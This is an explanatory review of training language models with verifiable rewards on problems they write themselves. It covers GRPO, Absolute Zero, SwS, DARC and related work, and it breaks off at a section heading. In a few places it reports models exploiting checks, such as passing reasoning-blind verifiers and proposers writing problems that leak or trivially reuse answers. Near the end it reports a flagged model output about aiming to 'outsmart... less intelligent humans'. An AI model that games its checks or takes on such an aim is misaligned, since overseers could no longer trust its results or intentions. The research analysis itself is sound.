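# Training language models on problems they write themselves: does the improvement generalise?

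## What is trained, and what counts as generalising

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks every attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. Since 2024 the method has become a standard stage in building models that solve mathematical problems and write code. People usually write or collect the problems, but in the variants covered here the model being trained, or a copy of it, writes them. Most variants also adjust the difficulty as the model improves, so the problems form a self-generated curriculum matched to the model's ability.

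Training a language model on problems it writes itself requires a proposer that writes the problems, a solver that attempts them, and a verifier that decides whether an answer is correct. The verifier is a program, such as a code interpreter or proof checker. The proposer and solver can be the same network, as in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used a Python interpreter as the verifier. Good problems with reliable answers take expert time to produce, and a model that writes its own could in principle keep training without expert-written problems. It is unclear whether a model that gets better at its own problems also gets better at anything else.

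### One step of training

Training often starts from a base model, a network trained to predict text from a very large corpus, with little or no further tuning. Reinforcement learning then needs a reward for each answer. Developers of chat models had mostly used a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, replaced that network with a simple function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero if not. For a school maths problem, the function extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. For code, a verifier can run a set of tests. Neither method checks the reasoning, so a muddled argument that reaches the right number earns full reward.

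Much of the later work turns these marks into an update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a procedure that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers one problem several times, and each answer in this group receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage, meaning those that score above the average of their own group, and lowers the probability of the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 answers per question and rule-based checks. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Results of this size have led researchers to ask where more problems could come from.

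Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then shifts the model towards whatever the two correct attempts had in common. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the attempts and the computing time is wasted.

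| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Reward variance p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A single correct attempt in a group gets a large advantage, but the total update to the model is largest when half the attempts are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with k correct attempts in a group of G, the update equals the contrast between the correct and wrong attempts multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G, which is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the solve rate, the fraction of attempts at a problem that are correct, then the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is p(1−p), which is zero at p = 0 and p =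 1 and highest at p = 1/2. A common variant of GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so its updates scale with p(1−p) instead of the square root, but they also peak at p = 1/2.

Problems with solve rates near 0 or 1 also produce more groups in which every attempt gets the same result, and those groups provide no training signal. If the solve rate is p, the chance of this in a group of G attempts is p^G + (1−p)^G. For eight attempts, that is under 1% at a solve rate of 50% and about 66% at a solve rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that includes solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model. They calculated that, at a group size of eight, 44% of the groups would provide no training signal for that model.

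This is a good argument for fitting problems to the learner, but it addresses only the size of an update, not its usefulness. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) points out that the contrast between correct and wrong attempts also varies from problem to problem, so p alone does not determine even the size. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the concern that discarding every uniform group steers the model towards problems of middling difficulty and away from the hard ones, where progress might matter most.

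The solve rate p also can't be observed directly, so a system that aims for a p of one half is working from a rough estimate. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) labelled problems as hard when a small model solved at most 10% of its attempts, then repeated the labelling with fresh attempts. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems labelled hard at least once were labelled hard both times. They project that reaching 90% would take 242 attempts per problem.

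### Choosing problems and writing them

How difficult a problem is depends on the model attempting it. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) replaced GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b on the same 15,470 problems, 32.3% of them moved between the categories "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Difficulty also changes as a model trains. *DAPO* (2025) found that the share of problems its model solved every time kept growing during training, which means that a fixed problem set provides less and less training signal.

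One response is to choose better among existing problems. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts a problem set into categories, such as difficulty levels, and draws more often from those that currently produce the largest advantages. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small network to predict which of about three million questions the model will answer correctly on some attempts but not others. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) drops problems whose solve rate falls outside a range, such as 0.25 to 0.75. All three methods, including the "self-evolving" one, select from existing problems with known answers and write no new ones.

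Writing new problems means training is not limited to an existing set. But the new problems have to make sense, and their correct answers have to come from somewhere, which are not concerns when selecting existing problems. If an answer in the key is wrong, the update pushes the model towards the error as strongly as it would have pushed it towards the correct answer.

Evidence that a good ordering of problems helps is therefore not evidence that self-written problems help. When a model improves after training on its own problems, part of the gain may come from RLVR itself, and the same training on an ordinary human-written set might have produced it. Only a comparison with training on such a set can show how much the model gained from writing its own problems.

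### Self-play before language models

The idea of a learner that sets its own tasks is older than its use in language models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split one agent into two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing it, for example by moving through a maze and flipping a switch. Bob must then undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. Bob's reward falls with the time he takes. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's time minus her own, and never less than zero, so she does best by setting the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. Because she has just done the task herself, a repeat is always possible. The method worked in mazes, in simulated control tasks and in a small part of the game StarCraft, where Bob learned the target task in fewer episodes than an agent without self-play. An Alice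 who acted at random helped far less. In the maze, the researchers also varied how often the light was off at the start of self-play, and the speed-up shrank as Alice's tasks grew less like the target task.

AlphaZero is the more famous precursor. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a network only the rules of a game and had it play against itself. Its only feedback was the result of each game, scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Within 24 hours of training, the program reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, and it then played 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish without a loss. Nobody had to write problems of suitable difficulty, because the network always played an opponent as strong as itself.

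The rules of a board game settle which moves are legal, when the game ends and who has won. Training and test are also the same activity. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, so skill at chess never had to carry over to Go. Open language has no rules that determine which of two essays is better, or whether a question was worth asking. A trainer can use another language model as the judge, but *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows that such judges can be unreliable. On 50 comparisons selected to expose a length bias, GPT-4o-Mini agreed with the human label 24% of the time, and 66% of the time when given an explicit marking scheme. The paper's survey of the field finds that self-play research is concentrated in domains where answers can be checked automatically, chiefly mathematics and code. Even there the analogy with chess is incomplete,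 because a program can confirm that an answer is right without assessing whether the problem was a good one.

### Four distances of transfer

Transfer means improvement on problems that differ from the training problems. Researchers measure it with held-out benchmarks, which are test sets of problems not used in training. The difference can be small or large, so readers need to know how different the test problems are to interpret a claim that a method generalises.

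The narrowest form of generalisation is to new problems from the same generator. Chen and colleagues trained on the three easiest levels of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given integers by arithmetic to reach a target, and held out 200 puzzles from each level. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the puzzles in random order scored 85.8% on the held-out ones.

Another form of generalisation is to harder problems of the same kind. Chen and colleagues also reserved the most difficult level of Countdown, on which the same model scored 56.6%. Their adaptive ordering raised the model's score on the easier levels to 87.2%, but left its score on the hardest level slightly lower, at 55.5%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, both scores rose, and the score on the hardest level went from 47.9% to 54.2%. A difference of one point on a few hundred puzzles may be noise, but these results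 do not suggest that a gain on the easier levels brings a gain on the hardest.

Generalising to a new task format is a bigger step. The Absolute Zero model practises on short programs. It predicts the output from the code and an input, works out an input from the code and an output, or reconstructs the code from examples of inputs and outputs. A test that asks for a program matching a written description is still a programming test, but it changes what the model has to produce.

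The farthest form of generalisation is to another field. Zhao and colleagues trained only on those code tasks and report that average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code. Such gains are the most interesting because the training problems look nothing like the test.

Some benchmarks do not fit a single distance from the training set. AIME, for example, can differ from it in both difficulty and style. Results from ordinary RLVR on human-written problems give some reason to expect narrow effects. *Tulu 3* used training sets for school maths, competition maths and following precise instructions, and scores rose on the three matching tests. In the final 8-billion-parameter model, the school maths score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over the whole set of evaluations rose from 64.4 to 64.8 and the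 score on a general knowledge test fell by half a point.

### Three explanations of a higher score

Suppose a model does score higher on a held-out benchmark. To say what changed, researchers use two measures. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem with solve rate p and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, which grows quickly: a problem the model solves 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. (How to estimate pass@k from a limited sample, and what a large k really measures, are matters of dispute.)

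The hoped-for explanation is new capability, where the model now solves problems that it could not solve before in any reasonable number of attempts. The second is sharpening, where training only raises the probability of answers the model could already produce. If the solve rate in the example rises from 5% to 80%, pass@1 increases by 75 points but pass@64 barely changes. Someone who asks for one answer is much better off, even though the model can't solve any new problems.

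The way RLVR works gives good reason to suspect sharpening. A group with no correct attempt produces no update, so the method can only reinforce successes the model has already produced. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the objective counts the total probability of correct answers and ignores how that probability is spread among them, so a model can lose all but one of its routes to a solution without losing reward. However, small gains can add up, and a self-generated curriculum relies on this possibility. Practice on problems the model solves half the time may raise its solve rate on harder ones from zero to something above it, which would make those problems trainable too.

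The third explanation is that the score rises without the model reasoning any better. The model may be recalling answers because the benchmark's problems were in its pretraining text (contamination), and further training can make that recall more reliable. Or the gain may be an artefact of measurement. A year's AIME has only 30 problems. Bae and colleagues report an AIME score of 3.3% for plain GRPO and 10.0% for a version that presents problems in a planned order, which means one correct answer versus three. On a test this small, the sampling error at such scores is around five points.

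## Problem sets generated before training begins

The simplest way to train on self-written problems is to generate them all before training starts. A model writes many problems, a filter removes the bad ones, and the solver trains on the rest as it would on a human-written set. This design is easier to study than one in which the solver and the model that writes the problems change together, because a researcher can swap the problem set and keep everything else the same. Its weakness is that the problems don't get harder as the solver improves.

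### From 175 examples to 52,000 instructions

The design is older than RLVR. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a worked example. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with no training in following instructions, write more in four steps:

1. GPT-3 receives eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two of its own, and writes new ones.
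2. It decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. It writes an example input and output. For classification tasks it chooses the answer first and then writes a matching input, because otherwise it favours one answer. (For a task about detecting grammar errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences.)
4. A filter drops instructions whose wording overlaps too much with existing ones, along with malformed examples. The rest join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

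The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. GPT-3 then learned to reproduce the outputs through supervised fine-tuning, without a reward or verifier. In a sample of 200, one of the researchers judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable.

The training still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark that measures overlap with a reference answer. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on an existing public collection of tasks instead gave 37.9, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human demonstrations, scored 40.8. On 252 new tasks that resembled everyday requests, human raters put the self-trained model 5% behind InstructGPT.

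Much of the gain on the benchmark probably came from learning what an answer looks like. The original GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the end of an answer. The benchmark score levelled off after a few hundred generated instructions, while ratings on the 252 everyday tasks kept rising until about 16,000 instructions.

### Adding a check

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, added the missing verifier. They used programming puzzles, each of which is a short Python function that returns "true" for a correct answer. In one generated puzzle, the correct answer is a number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added to it. A proposed solution is a second function that produces an answer, and running the two together shows whether the answer is correct, without an answer key.

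The model reads a sample from 155 human-written puzzles and writes new ones in the same style. A filter removes about half of the new puzzles because they are duplicates, don't parse or have trivial solutions. The model then attempts each remaining puzzle 128 times, and the interpreter discards the attempts that fail. Finally, the model trains on the surviving puzzle-solution pairs, again by supervised fine-tuning. The first round used 25,000 pairs and the second a million.

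The test was a set of 228 held-out human-written puzzles. For GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training data | Solutions checked? | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5% |
| 635 solutions to human-written puzzles | yes | 10.5% |
| 1 million pairs from a 125-million-parameter model | yes | 15.4% |
| 1 million pairs from a 1.3-billion-parameter model | yes | 18.9% |
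| 1 million pairs from the model itself | yes | 20.6% |
| 1 million pairs from Codex, a much stronger model | no | 21.5% |
| 1 million pairs from Codex | yes | 38.2% |

The model's own puzzles nearly tripled its score, and puzzles from a model about a twentieth of its size doubled it. The human-written puzzles helped less, but that set contained only 74,000 tokens (word fragments) and the self-written set contained 66 million, so the comparison doesn't show whether people or models write better training puzzles. The second round added little to the first, despite having forty times as many pairs. These gains show the nearest kind of transfer, since the researchers set out to generate puzzles resembling the test puzzles. They warned that training on millions of puzzles might make a model forget other things, such as English.

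### Starting from failures, or from successes

Under RLVR, the solver learns from its own attempts instead of copying written solutions. Since it learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, later projects use the solver's results to decide which problems to write.

In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) base new problems on those a model fails to learn. They first train the model, the solver, on existing maths problems and pick out those where its solve rate never reaches 50% and drifts downwards. A language model extracts the concepts behind these problems, recombines them within the same branch of mathematics and writes new problems, with more for the branches where the solver fails most. Another model attempts each new problem several times, and they keep the problem only if at least half of that model's answers agree. They then test the solver on the remaining problems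 and add those with a solve rate in a middle band, such as 25% to 75%, to the original set. Each solver gets about 40,000 new problems.

The control is good because it is the same model, trained for the same number of extra steps on the original problems alone. Across eight maths benchmarks, the new problems raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.7 to 56.7, and of a 32-billion-parameter model from 60.7 to 68.4. However, these averages use a single attempt at each AIME problem. On AIME 2025, the larger model's score rises from 6.7% to 40.0% on a single attempt, but only from 24.6% to 31.8% when averaged over 32 attempts. Using the 32-attempt scores for both years of AIME cuts the larger model's average gain from 7.7 points to 4.3, and the smaller model's from 10.0 to 8.3.

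*BenchEvolver* (2026) makes harder versions of problems that the model can already solve. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b attempted 880 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench five times each. For each problem it solved every time, it changed the reference solution so that the task needed a harder algorithm, then wrote a new problem statement and tests to match. The expected outputs came from running the new solution. A slow brute-force program, written from the statement alone, helped check that the statement and solution described the same task. A variant counted only if the model solved it less often than the original but at least once. This gave 586 variants of 404 problems.

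The researchers then trained gpt-oss-20b on the original problems, the variants, or both, running each setup twice. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts.

| Training set | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard (80 problems) | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy (96 problems) | Variants written by Gemini-3-Flash (35 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 | 30.5 |
| 880 originals | 45.1 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
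| 586 variants | 47.6 | 71.8 | 38.2 |
| Both | 48.7 | 72.9 | 37.3 |

Training on the variants gave better results than training on the originals, with fewer problems, so the amount of data can't explain the difference, but difficulty might. The model already solved at least 404 of the 880 originals every time, and these provide little training signal. *BenchEvolver* doesn't report a comparison with those easy originals removed, which would show whether the new problems add anything beyond a more suitable difficulty. The differences on the two public benchmarks are also small (2.5 points on 80 problems is two problems), and each score comes from whichever checkpoint in the training run did best on the test. The variants helped most on the third test, whose problems another model had produced by the same method.

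### Generators and synthetic environments

A program can also write the problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 procedural generators. Each produces unlimited problems of one kind, such as algebra exercises or logic puzzles, with adjustable difficulty and an automatic check. *TRON* (2026) applies the idea to 520 kinds of visual problem and lists SynLogic and Enigmata as similar text-based libraries. Procedural generators can supply a reliable answer with every problem, but they cover only the kinds of task their programmers thought of.

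Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category of tasks at a time. In 50-problem tests on a held-out task from the same category, scores rose by between 2.0 points for "cognition" puzzles and 11.7 points for algebra. Some gains in other categories were larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. But training on algebra lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles, from 6.5% to 4.2%.

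They also trained on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and tested on two human-written benchmarks. On the competition problems of MATH, the Qwen model improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1 points. On the school problems of GSM8K, both gained half a point, which is less than the standard error. All these tests compare the trained models only with the untrained ones, so the gains include any that RLVR on other problems would also have produced. Some of the gains may also come from practice in formatting answers, which earned a separate reward during training.

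The strongest evidence of transfer from a fixed synthetic set comes from a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An automated agent builds each practice environment. Given a category such as trip planning, it fills a database with information from the web, writes tools for querying it, and then writes a task with a solution program and a checking program. The solution may access the data only through the tools. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the solution or the checking program. Once it passes, the agent makes the task harder. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The tasks were easy to check but hard to solve, and the model that wrote them was right only 12% of the time on a sample of 50.

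To test transfer, DeepSeek took a version of the model that had received only supervised training and gave it reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two other tests of tool use. The training included none of the environments or tools in these benchmarks. Another version, whose reinforcement learning covered only code and search, did not improve on these benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on just any agent task would therefore probably not have produced the gain, although human-written tasks of the same kind might have worked equally well.

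### Who wrote the problems

When a stronger model writes the problems or their answers, part of the weaker model's gain may come from distillation, the transfer of knowledge from the stronger model. In that case, the result is weak evidence about whether a model can improve by itself.

The confound appeared in early work. Wang and colleagues found that letting a later InstructGPT model rewrite the outputs improved the trained GPT-3 by a further 10%. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes that Alpaca, another early instruction-following model, used the Self-Instruct procedure with outputs from that same stronger model. In the puzzle experiment, checked data from Codex raised GPT-Neo's score by more than twice as much as GPT-Neo's own data did. But unchecked data from Codex helped only about as much as GPT-Neo's checked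 data, so a verifier can make up for a good deal of weakness in the model that writes the problems.

RLVR leaves less room for distillation than fine-tuning does, because the solver learns only whether its own answer matches the expected one and never trains on the stronger model's reasoning. *SwS* also removes a problem unless the solver already reaches the expected answer in roughly a quarter of its attempts. The stronger model can therefore indicate which of the solver's answers are right and which problems are worth practising, but it can't demonstrate a new technique.

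Even limited help from other models may matter. In the main *SwS* experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the problems and separate reasoning models answered them. When Liang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model do every step itself, its average was 1.2 points above the control, or 0.4 points using the 32-attempt AIME scores. They suspect that the model could not write sufficiently complex problems, and they attribute its decline on AIME to an original training set that already suited that test. The solver and its starting data also differed from those in the 7-billion-parameter experiment, so the smaller gain does not isolate the effect of a stronger writer.

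*LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026) directly tested how the choice of problem writer affects reasoning over long documents. A model that reads long texts poorly can't be trusted to write questions about them, so in this method the model writes the questions before the documents. It writes a short outline containing fictional people and companies, facts about them, misleading near-duplicates of those facts, and questions with answers, then expands the outline into eight long documents. The model trains on the questions it answers correctly on some attempts but not others, and on finding one passage in a long conversation.

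For the comparison, a model with 397 billion parameters wrote questions about real web documents. The number of questions, the retrieval exercises and the training settings stayed the same, and each solver again kept only questions of suitable difficulty. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.7 across five benchmarks before training, 56.0 after training with the large model's questions and 57.4 after training with its own. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 44.6, 44.8 and 45.7.

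The smaller model evidently did not need a stronger writer to improve here. It is less certain that self-written questions are better. The large model's questions came with much shorter texts, at a median of 4,700 tokens against 19,400 for the smaller model's own, which could matter because the benchmarks test long reading. Changing the ratio of reasoning to retrieval exercises from 2:1 to 1:1 also lowered the smaller model's average by 1.5 points, about as much as changing the writer did. The self-written set also had flaws. In one question that passed the filter, the outline gave the same railway company two different founders.

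### Fixed sets against adaptive ones

A fixed problem set can't adapt as the solver improves, but a proposer that tries to adapt may always lag behind. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) argues this with a simple model in which a solver of ability φ has a solve rate of 1/(1+e^(τ−φ)) on questions of difficulty τ. A proposer that aims for a solve rate of one half should set τ equal to φ. Suppose its questions are slightly too hard, so it learns to write easier ones. If the solver's next update raises φ above τ, the old questions are now too easy, and the proposer should have learned to write harder ones instead.

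The reversal affects only questions that lie within one solver update of the target, so by this argument fluctuation is more likely than collapse. The researchers did find irregular behaviour when they reran R-Zero, a method in which proposer and solver take turns training. The fourth proposer wrote easier questions than the third, whichever solver attempted them.

Their own method first trains the proposer against a fixed solver. The proposer receives a document and a target solve rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and its reward is higher the closer its question's solve rate is to the target. It then stops learning and writes the whole problem set, which the solver trains on from easy to hard. A copy of the solver that can read the document attempts each question repeatedly, and a majority vote among its answers gives the pseudo-label. The solver being trained receives only the question.

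*DARC* raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on nine benchmarks from 49.9 to 56.3. R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which both keep adapting the proposer, reached 53.7 and 52.8. The closest comparison is with SPICE, an adaptive method that Fan and colleagues ran on the same documents, and *DARC* beat it by 2.0 to 2.4 points on three models. But the methods also differ in ways other than timing, and no experiment changed only whether the proposer keeps learning.

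Some of the gain also came from the documents. Continuing to train the 4-billion-parameter model on the same text alone raised its maths average from 53.1 to 62.9, compared with 66.7 for *DARC*. Ordinary RLVR on about 12,000 human-written maths problems raised it to 65.5. *DARC* therefore beat the human-written problems by about one point, and it used 20,000 outside documents to do so.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9 on maths with questions from the 4-billion-parameter proposer, and 71.1 with questions from its own proposer. This suggests that fitting questions closely to the solver matters less than expected.

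Stojanovski and colleagues found that a model learning to spell words backwards did better when the difficulty adapted to its accuracy. It started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its accuracy passed 70%, while another model practised on all lengths from the start. The first model learned faster and finished ahead, even on the longest words. But the second model's problems weren't ordered from easy to hard, so the benefit may have come from the order rather than from adapting to the solver. A fixed set can also provide that order, as *DARC* does, until the solver masters the hardest problems in it.

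## Problems checked by running code

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), one model both proposes and solves problems, starting without any problem set. It writes short Python programs and turns them into problems. The Python interpreter computes the answers, so no person or stronger model has to supply them. Zhao and colleagues published the method at NeurIPS in 2025 and reported that it beat models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. The "zero data" in their title applies only to this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human-written code and mathematics.

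### One program, three tasks

Each problem comes from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. AZR hides one of them and asks the solver for it. One program in the paper takes a list of n numbers, sorts it, multiplies the smallest number by n, the next by n − 1 and so on, and adds up the results. For the list [3, 1, 4, 2], it computes 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 and returns 20. This program can serve in all three of AZR's tasks:

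| Task | What the solver receives | What it must give | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [3, 1, 4, 2] | The output | 20 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 20 | An input | [3, 1, 4, 2], but also [4, 3, 2, 1] or [20] |
| Induction | Five inputs with their outputs, such as [1, 2, 2, 3] → 17 and [5] → 5, and a short message | A program | Any program that also gives the right outputs for five hidden inputs |

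Deduction makes the solver trace a program step by step, while abduction often leads it to try inputs until one gives the required output. Because different inputs can give the same output, the verifier runs the program on the solver's input and compares the result with the required output. In induction, the hidden inputs guard against a program that merely lists the right output for each example.

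Infinitely many programs fit five examples, so for induction the proposer also writes a message to the solver. For the program above, the message describes nearly every step of the code: sort the list, multiply each element by n minus its position, and compute the sum. The proposer's instructions also allow the message to be a coding question. Some induction problems are therefore much like those in an ordinary coding benchmark, which describes a program in words and asks for the code. Other messages contain very little information, such as one that states only that the function turns a list of whole numbers into a single whole number.

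The paper also includes a solver's work on this induction problem. The solver wrote a correct program but made several arithmetic errors when checking it by hand and concluded that the output for [5] should be 0. The program would still earn full reward.

### Writing and checking the problems

For deduction and abduction, the proposer receives six earlier triplets and an instruction to write something different, and it returns a program with one input. For induction, it receives an existing program and returns ten inputs and a message. The interpreter then runs the program on each input to get the outputs. The proposer doesn't have to work out the answer to its own problem, so it can write problems that it can't solve.

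A problem is valid if it passes three checks:

1. The program runs without an error and returns something.
2. It uses none of a list of forbidden modules, such as those for random numbers, the date or controlling other processes.
3. It returns the same output when run twice.

Every valid problem goes into a buffer for its task type, regardless of the reward the proposer earned for it. Problems from the buffers serve as examples for later proposals and fill out a batch when the proposer writes too few valid ones. Before training begins, the model fills the buffers, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also tried filling them with LeetCode programming exercises. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same value, and maths scores ended lower.

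The checks confirm that the answer is right, but not that the problem matches its description. One proposal in the paper is for a matrix puzzle that is meant to require long, multi-step reasoning, and its comments describe zigzag and "hill-climbing" patterns. But the program uses only the length of its input list, so any list of 20 items produces the required output. A solver still has to work that out, but the task is much odder than the comments suggest.

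Some programs also contained the answer, or part of it, in a variable that the solver could read. Removing these variables lowered performance, and so did removing the comments. Zhao and colleagues kept both the variables and the comments. They suspect that comments act as hints that make some otherwise impossible problems solvable. An attempt to make problems harder by having new programs build on earlier ones failed because the proposer often wrote a program that called the old one and returned its result unchanged.

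### Rewards for two roles

To score a valid problem, AZR has the solver attempt it eight times and calculates the solve rate s. The proposer's reward is

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

A problem the solver gets right once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one it gets right four times gets 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the reward is highest for the hardest problems the solver can still sometimes solve.

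Chance reduces the difference, because all eight attempts at a problem with true solve rate p fail with probability (1−p)^8, and the proposer then gets nothing. Its expected reward is therefore (1−p) − (1−p)^8, which peaks at 0.65 when the solve rate is about 26%. The expected reward is 0.50 at a solve rate of 50% and 0.29 at 5%. On average, the proposer thus does best with problems somewhat harder than those solved 50% of the time, for which a GRPO update is largest.

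The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted answer. Proposals that fail the checks also receive a penalty.

AZR then updates the model on both roles together. Unlike GRPO, it uses one attempt per problem and compares it with other responses in the batch for the same task and role. With three tasks and two roles, this gives six separate averages and standard deviations, so a deduction answer isn't marked down because induction is easier. But the advantage depends partly on the problem's difficulty. A correct answer to a trivial problem counts as above average if the solver fails many other problems of that type.

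### Gains near and far from the training tasks

The tests closest to training use the same tasks on programs from outside the training loop. In CRUXEval, a model predicts a program's output or input, and in part of LiveCodeBench it predicts outputs. Scores on these tests rose throughout training for the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter code-specialised models were still improving after 200 steps, by which point the 3-billion-parameter one had levelled off.

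Writing code from a description is less similar to the training problems, though the induction messages make it more similar than it seems. Zhao and colleagues averaged scores on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and the code-writing part of LiveCodeBench. The 7-billion-parameter coder model's average rose from 56.6 to 61.6, mostly because its LiveCodeBench score rose from 19.9 to 31.7. Its MBPP+ score rose by 0.3 points. The average for the general model of the same size rose from 52.0 to 55.2, but its HumanEval+ score fell by 1.9 points.

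Mathematics is the farthest field they tested, with an average over six benchmarks:

| Starting model | Coding before | Coding after | Maths before | Maths after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 | 7.0 |
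| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.5 | 58.2 | 28.7 | 41.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

These scores come from a single answer to each problem. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 7-billion-parameter coder model solved four more problems when it went from 6.7% to 20.0% on AIME 2024. It also solved two more on AIME 2025. Those six problems account for 3.3 points of its 15.2-point gain in the maths average. Noise on small tests can't explain the rest, because the model improved by 16 to 19 points on each of the three larger benchmarks (MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench).

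Low starting scores may explain more of it. The 14-billion-parameter coder model began with a lower maths average than the 7-billion-parameter one, and solved no AIME problems at all. The larger model is unlikely to have known less mathematics, so these models probably had not yet learned to answer exam questions in the expected way, and training probably brought out ability they already had. The results after training fit this account. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the coder and general models started between 3 and 9 points apart in maths and finished about one point apart.

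This also weakens the claim that larger models gain more. The overall gain grows with size among the coder models, from 5.7 to 10.2 to 13.2, but the general models gained 7.0 and 8.0. The larger general model's HumanEval+ score fell from 78.0 to 70.7.

Llama-3.1-8B improved much less, from 16.0 to 19.2 overall. Nearly all its coding gain came from LiveCodeBench, where it had started at zero. The same model reached 20.5 in SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that trained it on human-written maths problems. Zhao and colleagues also flagged a passage from the Llama run as a safety concern. While designing a problem, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Its instructions had asked for an IQ test that would challenge a test subject, so the model may just have been exaggerating them.

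### Comparing models with the same start

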